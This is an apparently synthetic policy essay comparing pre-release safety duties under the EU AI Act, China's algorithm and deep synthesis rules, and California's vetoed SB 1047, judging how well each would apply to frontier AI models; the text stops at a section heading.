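# Safety duties before release in the EU AI Act, China's deepfake rules and California's SB 1047, and which of them work for frontier AI models

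## What a safety duty before release is, and how to judge whether it suits frontier models

A pre-deployment safety duty is a legal obligation for a developer to assess, document or reduce risk before it releases an AI product or model. Makers of medicines, aircraft and cars have had similar duties for decades, but those for AI are recent. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese regulators wrote them for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the European Union included them in its AI Act, and California's legislature included them in SB 1047, a bill that never took effect.

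Only the California bill was written mainly for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). China's regulators signed their deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, according to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Lawmakers therefore wrote many of the existing rules for other products, and it is not obvious which of those rules would do any good if applied to a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

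### Forms of duty

A safety duty can take several forms, and an ordinary car illustrates most of them. Its driver needs a licence, so the state tests the person first and can refuse. An American carmaker certifies that each new car meets federal safety standards, without waiting for government approval. The buyer registers the car, which is a kind of filing that puts its details on an official record without an official judging whether it is safe. A mechanic who repairs the brakes owes a standard of care before handing the car back. The law requires the mechanic to be as careful as a competent person would be, but does not list the steps. The crash-test rating on the window sticker is disclosure, which informs buyers and leaves the choice to them.

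*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief, defines several of these forms for AI. Disclosure means sharing information about a system with the public. Registration means giving information to a regulator, possibly with a ban on unregistered models. Licensing means getting government approval before developing or deploying a system. The brief also covers audits, in which an auditor verifies compliance before or after release. An audit is perhaps better seen as a way of checking the other duties, since an auditor needs a rule or standard to check against.

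Licensing is the strictest of these and has drawn the most argument. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, starts from how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. A manufacturer proposes a design, works out ground and flight tests with the agency, runs them on prototypes, and may sell the aircraft only once the agency has verified the results. (The agency calls this type certification, but it is really a licence because the state must give approval first.) Under the AI version, a regulator would have to authorise any training run above a large computing threshold, would set requirements during training, and would permit release only after experiments show the model meets them. The case for licensing is that few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few to examine, and that the process would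 bring out safety information that only the companies hold. Guha and colleagues object that licensing needs a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for tests before sale, which would take months or years to establish, and that it may entrench the companies rich enough to comply.

On paper, none of the three instruments is a licence of this kind. The US federal government has not moved towards one either. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and expressly provided that nothing in the order should be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

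Liability, by contrast, applies after harm has occurred. If an airbag fails, the injured driver sues the maker, and the prospect of paying damages gives every maker a reason to be careful in advance, without anyone in government having to foresee the defect. The weakness is that somebody has to be hurt first. *Certified Safe* retells the standard example. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill put a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide on sale after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The firm sent out 633 crates. A laboratory of the American Medical Association tested the liquid for toxicity only after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and found diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time federal inspectors retrieved what was left. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling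 a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to refuse a drug until amendments in 1962 gave it 180 and added trials of effectiveness.

How far the example applies depends on the kind of harm. Liability may be enough where the damage is modest and a court can trace it to a product. *Certified Safe* points to a different kind of case, in which large populations bear the risk while the developer takes most of the reward. A company cannot pay for harm beyond its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little in the worst cases. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the EU's law as a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance. They think this may ease the worry that regulators always lag behind the technology, but they leave open whether authorities can enforce the law and whether it will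 last.

A standard of care also overlaps with liability, because courts usually judge reasonable care after something has gone wrong. But a law can also let officials enforce the standard before anyone comes to harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), for example, would have let the state's Attorney General seek a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

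### Frontier models and training computation

Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce, and can serve as the base for many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, uses the term "frontier models" for the most capable of them. More exactly, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so the models that qualify change quickly. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the report's examples from March 2025, are now well behind the frontier.

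EU law defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products, according to the text reproduced in the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Recital 97*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems for the sake of legal certainty. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a system as an application and a model as the infrastructure beneath it, which needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

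Most product safety law starts from what a product is for. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters among the high-risk uses. The maker of that software knows its purpose, can gather CVs like the ones employers will feed into it, and can measure whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A general-purpose model may draft a letter, find a flaw in an operating system or explain a laboratory procedure, depending on what its users, or the companies that build on it, decide. It has no single intended use for a set of test cases to represent. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the law review article behind the Stanford brief, identifies this as the technical difficulty with licensing, because it is hard to define standards that hold whatever the application.

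Without a specific use to attach duties to, legislators have turned to the computing power used to train a model. They measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, though people often use the same letters for operations per second. SB 1047 used both measures. Its main threshold for a model was more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) in training, at a cost above $100 million. Its threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, the smallest cluster covered by the bill would have performed 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

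FLOP is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it is only a proxy for danger. Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and that smaller models may be powerful enough to matter. Bommasani and colleagues accept thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, provided policymakers can change the number or replace the measure with a better one as the technology changes.

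### The three instruments

China's rules consist of two regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using generative or similar algorithms to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted both, and other ministries co-signed them. Both allow a provider to make the algorithm filing up to ten working days after its service starts, so this duty can fall shortly after release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before they began to apply.

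| Instrument | Issuing body | Date adopted | What it covers | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | European Parliament and Council | 13 June 2024 | AI systems for listed sensitive purposes, and AI safety parts of regulated products | Conformity assessment: the provider shows that the system meets the legal requirements | Act partly in application; high-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
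| China's recommendation algorithm rules | CAC and three other state bodies | 31 December 2021 | Online services that use algorithms to recommend content | Algorithm filing and a security self-assessment, for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people | In force since 1 March 2022 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | CAC and two ministries | 25 November 2022 | Services that generate or alter content with AI, and their technical suppliers | Algorithm filing, security assessment and marking of synthetic content | In force since 10 January 2023 |
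| California's SB 1047 | California Legislature | Passed 28 August (Assembly) and 29 August 2024 (Senate) | Models above thresholds of training computation and cost | Written safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, reasonable care | Vetoed 29 September 2024; never law |

CalMatters' *SB 1047*, an entry in a database of Californian legislation, lists the bill as "Failed". No developer ever wrote a safety protocol under SB 1047 and no court interpreted its standard of care, so one can judge it only as a design. Its defeat is weak evidence about the quality of that design, because the rules companies will accept may well differ from the rules that would reduce risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the heaviest state bills had failed while lighter ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

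### Five conditions for transfer

A feature of one of these laws may work well for the products its drafters had in mind and badly for a frontier model. It transfers if, when a legislature applies it to a frontier model, it meets five conditions:

1. The duty attaches to something a frontier developer has.
2. The duty applies by the time the hazard can arise.
3. An assessor can determine compliance from evidence that exists.
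4. Someone other than the developer can check it.
5. An authority can impose a consequence for a breach.

No statute contains this list. It is a more detailed version of a question that Guha and colleagues raise about any AI regulation, whether compliance is technically and institutionally feasible. Like their 2024 article, the list leaves out politics. It also leaves out their other question, whether compliance would address the harm, so a duty could meet all five conditions and still fail to address it. On biological weapons, for instance, they suggest that tighter rules for laboratories might achieve more than rules for language models.

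The condition about attachment comes first because a duty binds a developer only if it attaches to something the developer has or does. The AI Act's high-risk rules attach largely to a use, and a company that sells access to a general-purpose model may never state one. But every frontier developer has training runs, employees and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and a law can attach duties to any of these.

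Some hazards arise before release, which is when a product law would naturally apply. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes licences to deploy a model from licences to develop one, and argues that a deployment licence alone may be inadequate because thieves could steal the model, or insiders leak it, before deployment. *Certified Safe* points out that the weights amount to a single computer file, so anyone who copies it gets the trained model without paying to train it. CSIS reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Such a model is dangerous in a thief's hands as soon as it has this ability, even if it has not been released.

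AI differs most from aviation in how well tests can show that a product is safe. An aircraft maker can load a wing far beyond what it will meet in flight and record what happens. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) found no comparably rigorous science of AI evaluation, and even *Certified Safe* lists the design of reliable experiments among the major obstacles to its own proposal. If a law requires proof of safety that no test can supply, the regulator must either refuse every model or accept paperwork instead. Narrower duties work better here because an inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run and kept the results.

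The sulfanilamide case showed why outside checking matters. Massengill's own laboratory passed the drug, and a laboratory with no stake in the sale found the poison. Guha and colleagues observe that a few self-interested private actors hold most of the knowledge about AI risk. A legal right to inspect does not solve this if nobody is competent to use it. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs take government jobs, by their figures, and auditors paid by the developer may approve models without real scrutiny. They propose that government supervise private auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

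Finally, a safety duty needs a consequence for a bad result, such as a fine, an order to withdraw the model or a court injunction. Without one, the developer decides what the result means. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before public release, according to CSIS. These evaluations cover frontier models and put someone other than the developer in charge of the testing. But the framework is voluntary, and an alarming result does not in itself bar a release.

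Partial success of this sort is common. China's deep synthesis rules require a digital watermark in all generated content, as Sheehan notes. Every developer of a generative model has outputs to mark, and the duty applies as soon as they exist. However, Guha and colleagues report that experts heavily dispute whether text can be watermarked reliably. Without a reliable watermark, an inspector who finds an unmarked passage may be unable to tell whether a model wrote it. The duty may therefore transfer for video but not for text. Some failures are easier to repair because another duty can supply the missing part. For example, a published safety framework, in which a developer explains how it manages severe risks, changes little if nobody reads it critically, but it gives an outside auditor something definite to hold the company to.

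## Certifying a product for a stated use: the EU's conformity assessment

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by the harm their use could do. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (Danish Standards, 2026) describes four tiers. The lowest, which includes spell checkers and navigation tools, has no specific requirements. Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools have transparency duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with synthetic content. High-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, may go on sale only after they pass a conformity assessment. The Act bans the top tier. The European Commission's list of banned practices includes social scoring, reading employees' emotions at work, and scraping faces from the internet to build a database. General-purpose models have separate duties outside these tiers.

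### A CV-screening tool, from classification to sale

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, scores each one and shows recruiters the top five candidates. The Act calls this company the provider and calls an employer that uses the software the deployer. Most duties before sale fall on the provider.

The provider first works out whether its tool is high-risk under Article 6. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a product, or is itself a product, that must already undergo outside assessment under certain older EU safety laws, as many medical devices must. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's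 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), although the Commission can add to it. Point 4(a) covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so this tool is on the list.

Tools that could run on the same language model can be classified differently because of small differences in use. In the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. A tool that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, because it performs a narrow task with no material effect on who gets the job. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV falls outside the employment category.

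A provider cannot qualify for the exemption by adding a human reviewer or by splitting the tool into modules that look harmless on their own. It also cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and still register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley.

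Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself:

| Article | Requirement | For the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Find and reduce, for example, the risk that the tool rejects good candidates because of a disability |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Train and test on applications like those employers will receive |
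| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file from which an authority can assess compliance |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Record events so that someone can later trace what the tool did |
| 13 | Transparency towards deployers | Give employers instructions that state the tool's purpose, accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand a score and override it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure errors, and resist tricks such as hidden text in a CV |

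Much of this depends on knowing what the tool will be used for, and even then testing for bias can be difficult. To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law normally restricts processing such data. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 allows it in exceptional cases, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and requires the provider to delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

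Besides the technical file, which describes the product, Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system. This means written procedures for how the company designs, tests and monitors its products and who is accountable for each step.

The provider can then carry out the conformity assessment, which for a CV-screening tool follows the internal control procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its own technical file to see whether the tool meets the requirements in the table. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file.

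If everything is in order, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the tool's compliance, and must keep the document for ten years. It puts the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers sold in Europe, on the tool and enters the tool in the public EU database. The tool can then go on sale, even if no official or independent expert has examined it.

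### When an outside body assesses the system

Internal control is the rule for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The exception is biometrics, as the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the provision on conformity assessment, explains. For example, a company might make software for finding a particular face in recorded CCTV footage. If it has fully followed harmonised standards (official technical specifications for meeting the Act), it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state. If the standards do not exist, or the company has followed only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it has applied substitute specifications from the Commission. If the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. The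 biometrics rules do not cover software that unlocks a phone by checking one face against one stored picture.

In the outside procedure, set out in Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, which the provider checks itself under internal control. The notified body can ask for further tests, or run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body as well.

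The maker of the CV tool does its own assessment, whether or not standards exist. This seems lenient, given that an unfair hiring tool could affect as many people as a face-matching tool. The Commission can move the other seven areas to outside assessment, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### Late standards and the postponement

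Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which doesn't much help a company decide whether its tool is good enough to sell. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards are supposed to turn such words into technical specifications. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that doubts the system must prove that it does not comply. The presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

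In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards by August 2025, covering ten areas from risk management to cybersecurity. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure": if a draft did well in its public enquiry, they would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition.

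The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management. An international standard for managing AI already existed, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's. EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Danish Standards reported that in July 2026 the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment. The drafts on bias and on data quality, which the maker of a CV tool probably needs most, had not yet reached that stage.

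Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. It moved the start date of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and that of the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union officially justified the delay by saying that standards and guidance were late and that national authorities and assessment arrangements had been set up slowly, which together made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. The argument is strong for biometrics. The Official Journal listed no harmonised standard for the Act on 2 August 2026, so makers of biometric systems would generally have needed a notified body while member states were late in setting up the system for assessing them. Some could have been unable to sell a good product lawfully. The argument is weaker for the CV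 tool, because its maker needs no notified body and the duty to use representative data does not depend on a standard. The company would have had to use its own judgement and accept some legal risk.

The delay does the most harm through a transitional rule in the same regulation. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so once the provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can go on selling others. A CV tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new employers for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The delay adds sixteen months in which providers can release products that may never face the rules. It also gives them a reason to launch early and then put off large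 redesigns, including ones that would make a tool fairer. The delay itself is defensible, at least for biometrics, but it would have done less harm if the exemption had an end date for private customers too.

### Certification without a single purpose

Conformity assessment compares a stable product with agreed standards for an intended purpose. One could object that this is no use for frontier models, because a frontier model has no single purpose, its developer replaces it every few months, and experts have not agreed on how to test it. If certification needs a single purpose, a stable product and agreed tests, it fails for these models, but the three premises of the objection are not equally strong.

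Certification under the Act applies to AI systems, so it would cover a chatbot such as ChatGPT but not the model underneath. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of such a tool determines its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties if the use is high-risk. The European Commission gives more weight to the developer's own words in its draft guidelines. If a developer presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The draft is not binding, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes it as the best available guide to how authorities will act.

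Under the AI Act, a general-purpose system can have dozens of intended purposes. A developer that excluded no uses would have to show that its chatbot was accurate enough, and its data representative enough, for ranking job applicants, marking exams and scoring borrowers, among other uses. Most developers would presumably exclude those uses instead, in both their terms and their advertising.

An employer who uses the chatbot to rank candidates anyway changes its intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original developer must normally help the new provider with technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But under the EU's amended text, the developer owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk tier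 can therefore also release the developer from helping, leaving the employer to certify a system whose training data it has never seen. Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. This probably helps a software firm that negotiates a contract more than an employer with a monthly subscription.

A deeper problem is that the worst hazards of frontier models fall outside their intended purposes. A criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a bank's network is misusing it, because the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable misuse when it manages risks, but the potential for misuse does not make a system high-risk. A chatbot that excelled at hacking would need no conformity assessment if it were barred from all the uses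 in Annex III.

The high-risk tier has this defect, but EU product law in general need not. From 2 December 2026, the same amending regulation bans systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system whose design or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has adequate safeguards. A provider cannot avoid the ban by stating another purpose. Legislators could write a similar rule for hacking or biological weapons, but inspectors would need a reliable test for the dangerous ability. Such a test is easier to devise for sexual images than for help with a pathogen.

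### Model updates and missing standards

A certificate describes a product at one moment, so Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them in advance in the technical file for the original assessment.

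The maker of the CV tool can manage this. It might plan to retrain the tool every month on recent applications, and state in the file how much its error rates may change. A frontier developer could do something similar for minor adjustments, such as a change of tone. But it can hardly describe a new model's abilities in advance, because it learns much of what the model can do by testing it after training.

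How much repeated assessment would delay releases depends on who carries it out. Suppose a developer has a new model ready every three months, and a notified body takes four months to assess each one. In a year the developer would finish four models but could release only three. Under internal control there would be no queue, and assessment would take only as long as the developer's own tests and paperwork. Other companies could also have more work to do. If the CV tool runs on a rented model and the supplier replaces that model, the tool's maker must work out whether its own product has changed substantially, as must every other firm with a high-risk product built on the same model. These firms could avoid some of this work by paying to keep the old version, if the supplier still offers it.

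Instability makes certification slower and more expensive, but it does not rule certification out or make repeated assessment a bad idea. A chatbot that gains the ability to find flaws in operating systems is a different product for safety purposes, even under the same name. Article 43(4) might miss this change because its test is whether the system still complies for its intended purpose, and a model could become much better at hacking while ranking job applicants just as it did before. For frontier models, a gain in dangerous abilities would be a better trigger for reassessment.

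The lack of standards is a more serious obstacle. A usable standard for quality management, the area that depends least on how the technology works, arrived almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. Developers released several generations of models in that time. Standards for testing a frontier model would be harder to write, since Bommasani and colleagues found no rigorous science of evaluation to base them on.

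Certification is legally possible without standards. When none exist for a biometric system, the Act requires the provider to use a notified body, which must form its own view. Legislators also expect some notified bodies to assess general-purpose technology. The European Union's amending regulation created designation codes for assessors of generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and of "agentic AI". Where one company makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible, with some exceptions, for any outside assessment the Act requires, and must entrust the work to notified bodies. These assessments are still for a stated use, mainly in biometrics. A body asked whether a frontier model was safe in general would have no agreed measure of success. Two competent bodies might disagree about the same model, and since a provider may normally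 choose any notified body, it could pick the more lenient one.

### The parts that do not need a purpose

Conformity assessment has several parts, not just the single pass-or-fail test that the objection assumes, and some of them, most clearly the quality management system, would work for a company that could not say what its model was for. EN 18286, the standard for such systems, is not specific to any sector and covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC. A frontier developer can write down who may approve a release, which tests come first and what happens if a model fails one. An inspector can then check whether the staff followed these procedures.

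The technical file needs more adaptation, because the version for high-risk systems describes a system and its purpose. A developer can still record how it trained a model, on what data, and how the model performed in each test. The EU has already carried this part over to general-purpose models. The annexes listed by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, include one on the technical documentation that providers of these models prepare as part of their separate duties.

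Good procedures and records do not make a model safe. A company could follow a weak procedure exactly, document every step and still release a dangerous model. Internal control adds little protection against this, because the company that wrote the procedure also judges whether it is good enough. Annex VII gives an outside assessor, called a notified body, the technical documentation, the right to run further tests and, if necessary, access to the model. A notified body could use those powers to check a frontier developer's account of its own testing without having to certify that the model was safe for every use.

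## Filing with the state and passing its tests: China's algorithm and deepfake rules

The maker of a high-risk system in Europe usually assesses its own product, but in China, a company must give officials a test account before offering a chatbot to the public and wait until they are satisfied with the chatbot's answers. No single regulation describes this procedure. Officials added it to earlier rules for news feeds and face-swapping apps, which still apply.

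### From news feeds to chatbots

Sheehan traces the recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, to concern about Toutiao, an app that chooses news stories for each reader by algorithm and so threatened the Communist Party's control over what people read. Providers must be able to intervene by hand in lists of top searches to keep them in line with "mainstream value orientations". Drafters also added other protections. For example, users can switch recommendations off, and a delivery company whose algorithm schedules its riders must protect their pay and rest. The rules also cover search results and online shopping, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. The rules created the algorithm registry, the CAC's online filing system.

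The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023, after face-swap videos drew public attention. Technology companies persuaded regulators to avoid the more ominous word "deepfake", and the legal definition ended up covering much more than deepfakes. It includes software that answers questions in text, so the rules cover chatbots.

The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, require a chatbot's output to represent "core socialist values", according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The measures essentially repeat the earlier rules on filing and security assessment. A mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

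In 2026 the CAC and four other agencies added rules for AI companions and similar services that simulate a human personality. The final text, issued on 10 April and in effect from 15 July, is softer overall than the draft but stricter on children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a briefing by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. China still had no single national AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

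### What the deep synthesis rules require

A company that offers an app for putting users' faces into film scenes is a "service provider". If it rents the image model from another firm, that firm is a "technical supporter" and has many of the same duties. The articles below follow the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*.

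Before users can publish anything through the app, the provider must verify their identity, for instance by mobile or identity card number (Article 9). It must review users' inputs and the app's outputs, manually or automatically, and keep a database of illegal and harmful content (Article 10). When it finds such content, it must keep a record, report it to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. It must also correct false information that people spread with the app (Article 11) and handle complaints (Article 12).

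Under Article 14, if a user edits somebody else's face or voice, the provider should prompt the user to tell that person and get their separate consent. As worded, the provider only has to give this reminder and does not have to see the consent, so a user who wants to put a colleague's face into a pornographic film can presumably click past the message.

Article 15 requires the provider and the technical supporter to carry out a security assessment of any tool that edits faces or voices, and of any tool for other images that might involve national security or the national image. They can do this themselves or hire a professional institution. Article 20 also requires the provider to carry out a security assessment when it develops or launches a new product or function that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. If the film app added a feed where users shared their clips, the feed would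 probably need its own assessment.

The rules require every generated or edited item to carry a hidden label that does not interfere with its use, such as a digital watermark (Article 16). Content that could mislead people must also carry a visible label, and Article 17 lists the main cases: chatbots and writing tools that simulate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. Providers of other services need only offer users a way to add a visible label. Nobody may remove or hide either kind of label (Article 18).

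Article 19 extends the algorithm filing requirement to deep synthesis. Providers and technical supporters must display their filing number on their websites and apps once they have filed. App stores must check the filing and the security assessment, and stop distributing apps that break the rules (Article 13). If officials find a significant security risk, they can order a provider to suspend new registrations or other services (Article 21). Other laws set the penalties for violations.

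Most of these duties concern what users make and share, but two features matter for frontier models. First, the rules apply directly to the technical supporter, so a developer of a general-purpose model has its own duties in China, whatever its customers do with the model. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a model supplier mostly has to cooperate with the company that built the final product. Second, because of the app store's duty, the state does not have to find every unfiled app itself. A cloud platform that sells access to many companies' models could do the same job, but its checks would do little about a developer that sells only through its own website.

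### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

Algorithm filing, security assessment and the later filing of generative models have similar names and overlapping legal bases, but they happen at different times, and different people make the judgement in each.

| Procedure | Legal basis | When it falls due | Who judges the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation rules, Article 24, which the deep synthesis and generative AI rules adopt | Within ten working days of the start of service | Mainly the provider, in a self-assessment |
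| Security assessment | Recommendation rules, Article 27; deep synthesis rules, Articles 15 and 20; generative AI measures, Article 17 | When the company provides certain tools, or develops or launches a new product or function | The company, or an institution it hires |
| Filing of a generative model | Administrative practice under the generative AI measures | Before public launch | The CAC and its provincial offices, after testing |

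For the algorithm filing, a provider enters its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. Bit Wise calls the filing largely a formality. Because the deadline can fall after launch, the filing cannot by itself keep an unsafe product from the public. But app stores have to check whether an app has filed, so in practice a cautious store might refuse an app whose developer still has several of its ten days left to file.

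The phrase "security assessment" causes the most confusion. In the deep synthesis rules it usually means that a company examines its own product, but Article 21 uses the same words for inspections by the authorities. An older security assessment procedure, from 2018, covers new technologies and applications and involves the police. The CAC's April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures referred to it, and some lawyers then called the new model filing "security assessment 2.0". One lawyer told Bit Wise that companies "will inevitably be confused".

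Only the filing for generative models works as approval before launch. Bit Wise reconstructed the process from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first. If its product is open to the public, it then submits a longer file, which includes a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts through which the provincial office of the CAC can test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, possibly several times. Some lawyers said that the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not identify them.

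Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many firms only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The two accounts may partly describe different procedures, since the ordinary filing still exists alongside the new one. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because a company that cannot launch one until an official accepts its filing in effect needs a licence.

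Some of this may have changed since 2024, when the lawyers described the process as poorly formalised and constantly changing. The CAC was already considering lighter treatment for less risky models because it could not keep up with the filings. It has since created a separate route for products built on somebody else's filed model. If an app only calls a filed model through a programming interface, the local office registers it, and the app must show users the model's name and number.

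### Who can shape public opinion or mobilise people

The duty to file depends on whether a service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". The deep synthesis rules don't define this phrase, though Article 23 defines many others. For generative AI, officials apply it to almost any service open to the public, including ordinary chatbots and image generators, whether people use them through a website or an API.

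It is less certain whether the rules cover products for businesses. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials sometimes include tools meant only for companies. Baidu, which makes the ERNIE chatbot, has one algorithm filing as a service provider for its consumer app and another as technical support for its business products. The rules do not cover a model that its developer uses only for its own research and does not offer to the public.

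The category therefore depends on the size and kind of audience, with no threshold for computing power or ability. A simple poetry generator may need approval because anybody can use it. This approach makes more sense if the danger is that many people will read the wrong thing than if it is that a few people will get help with a cyberattack.

### The test a generative service must pass

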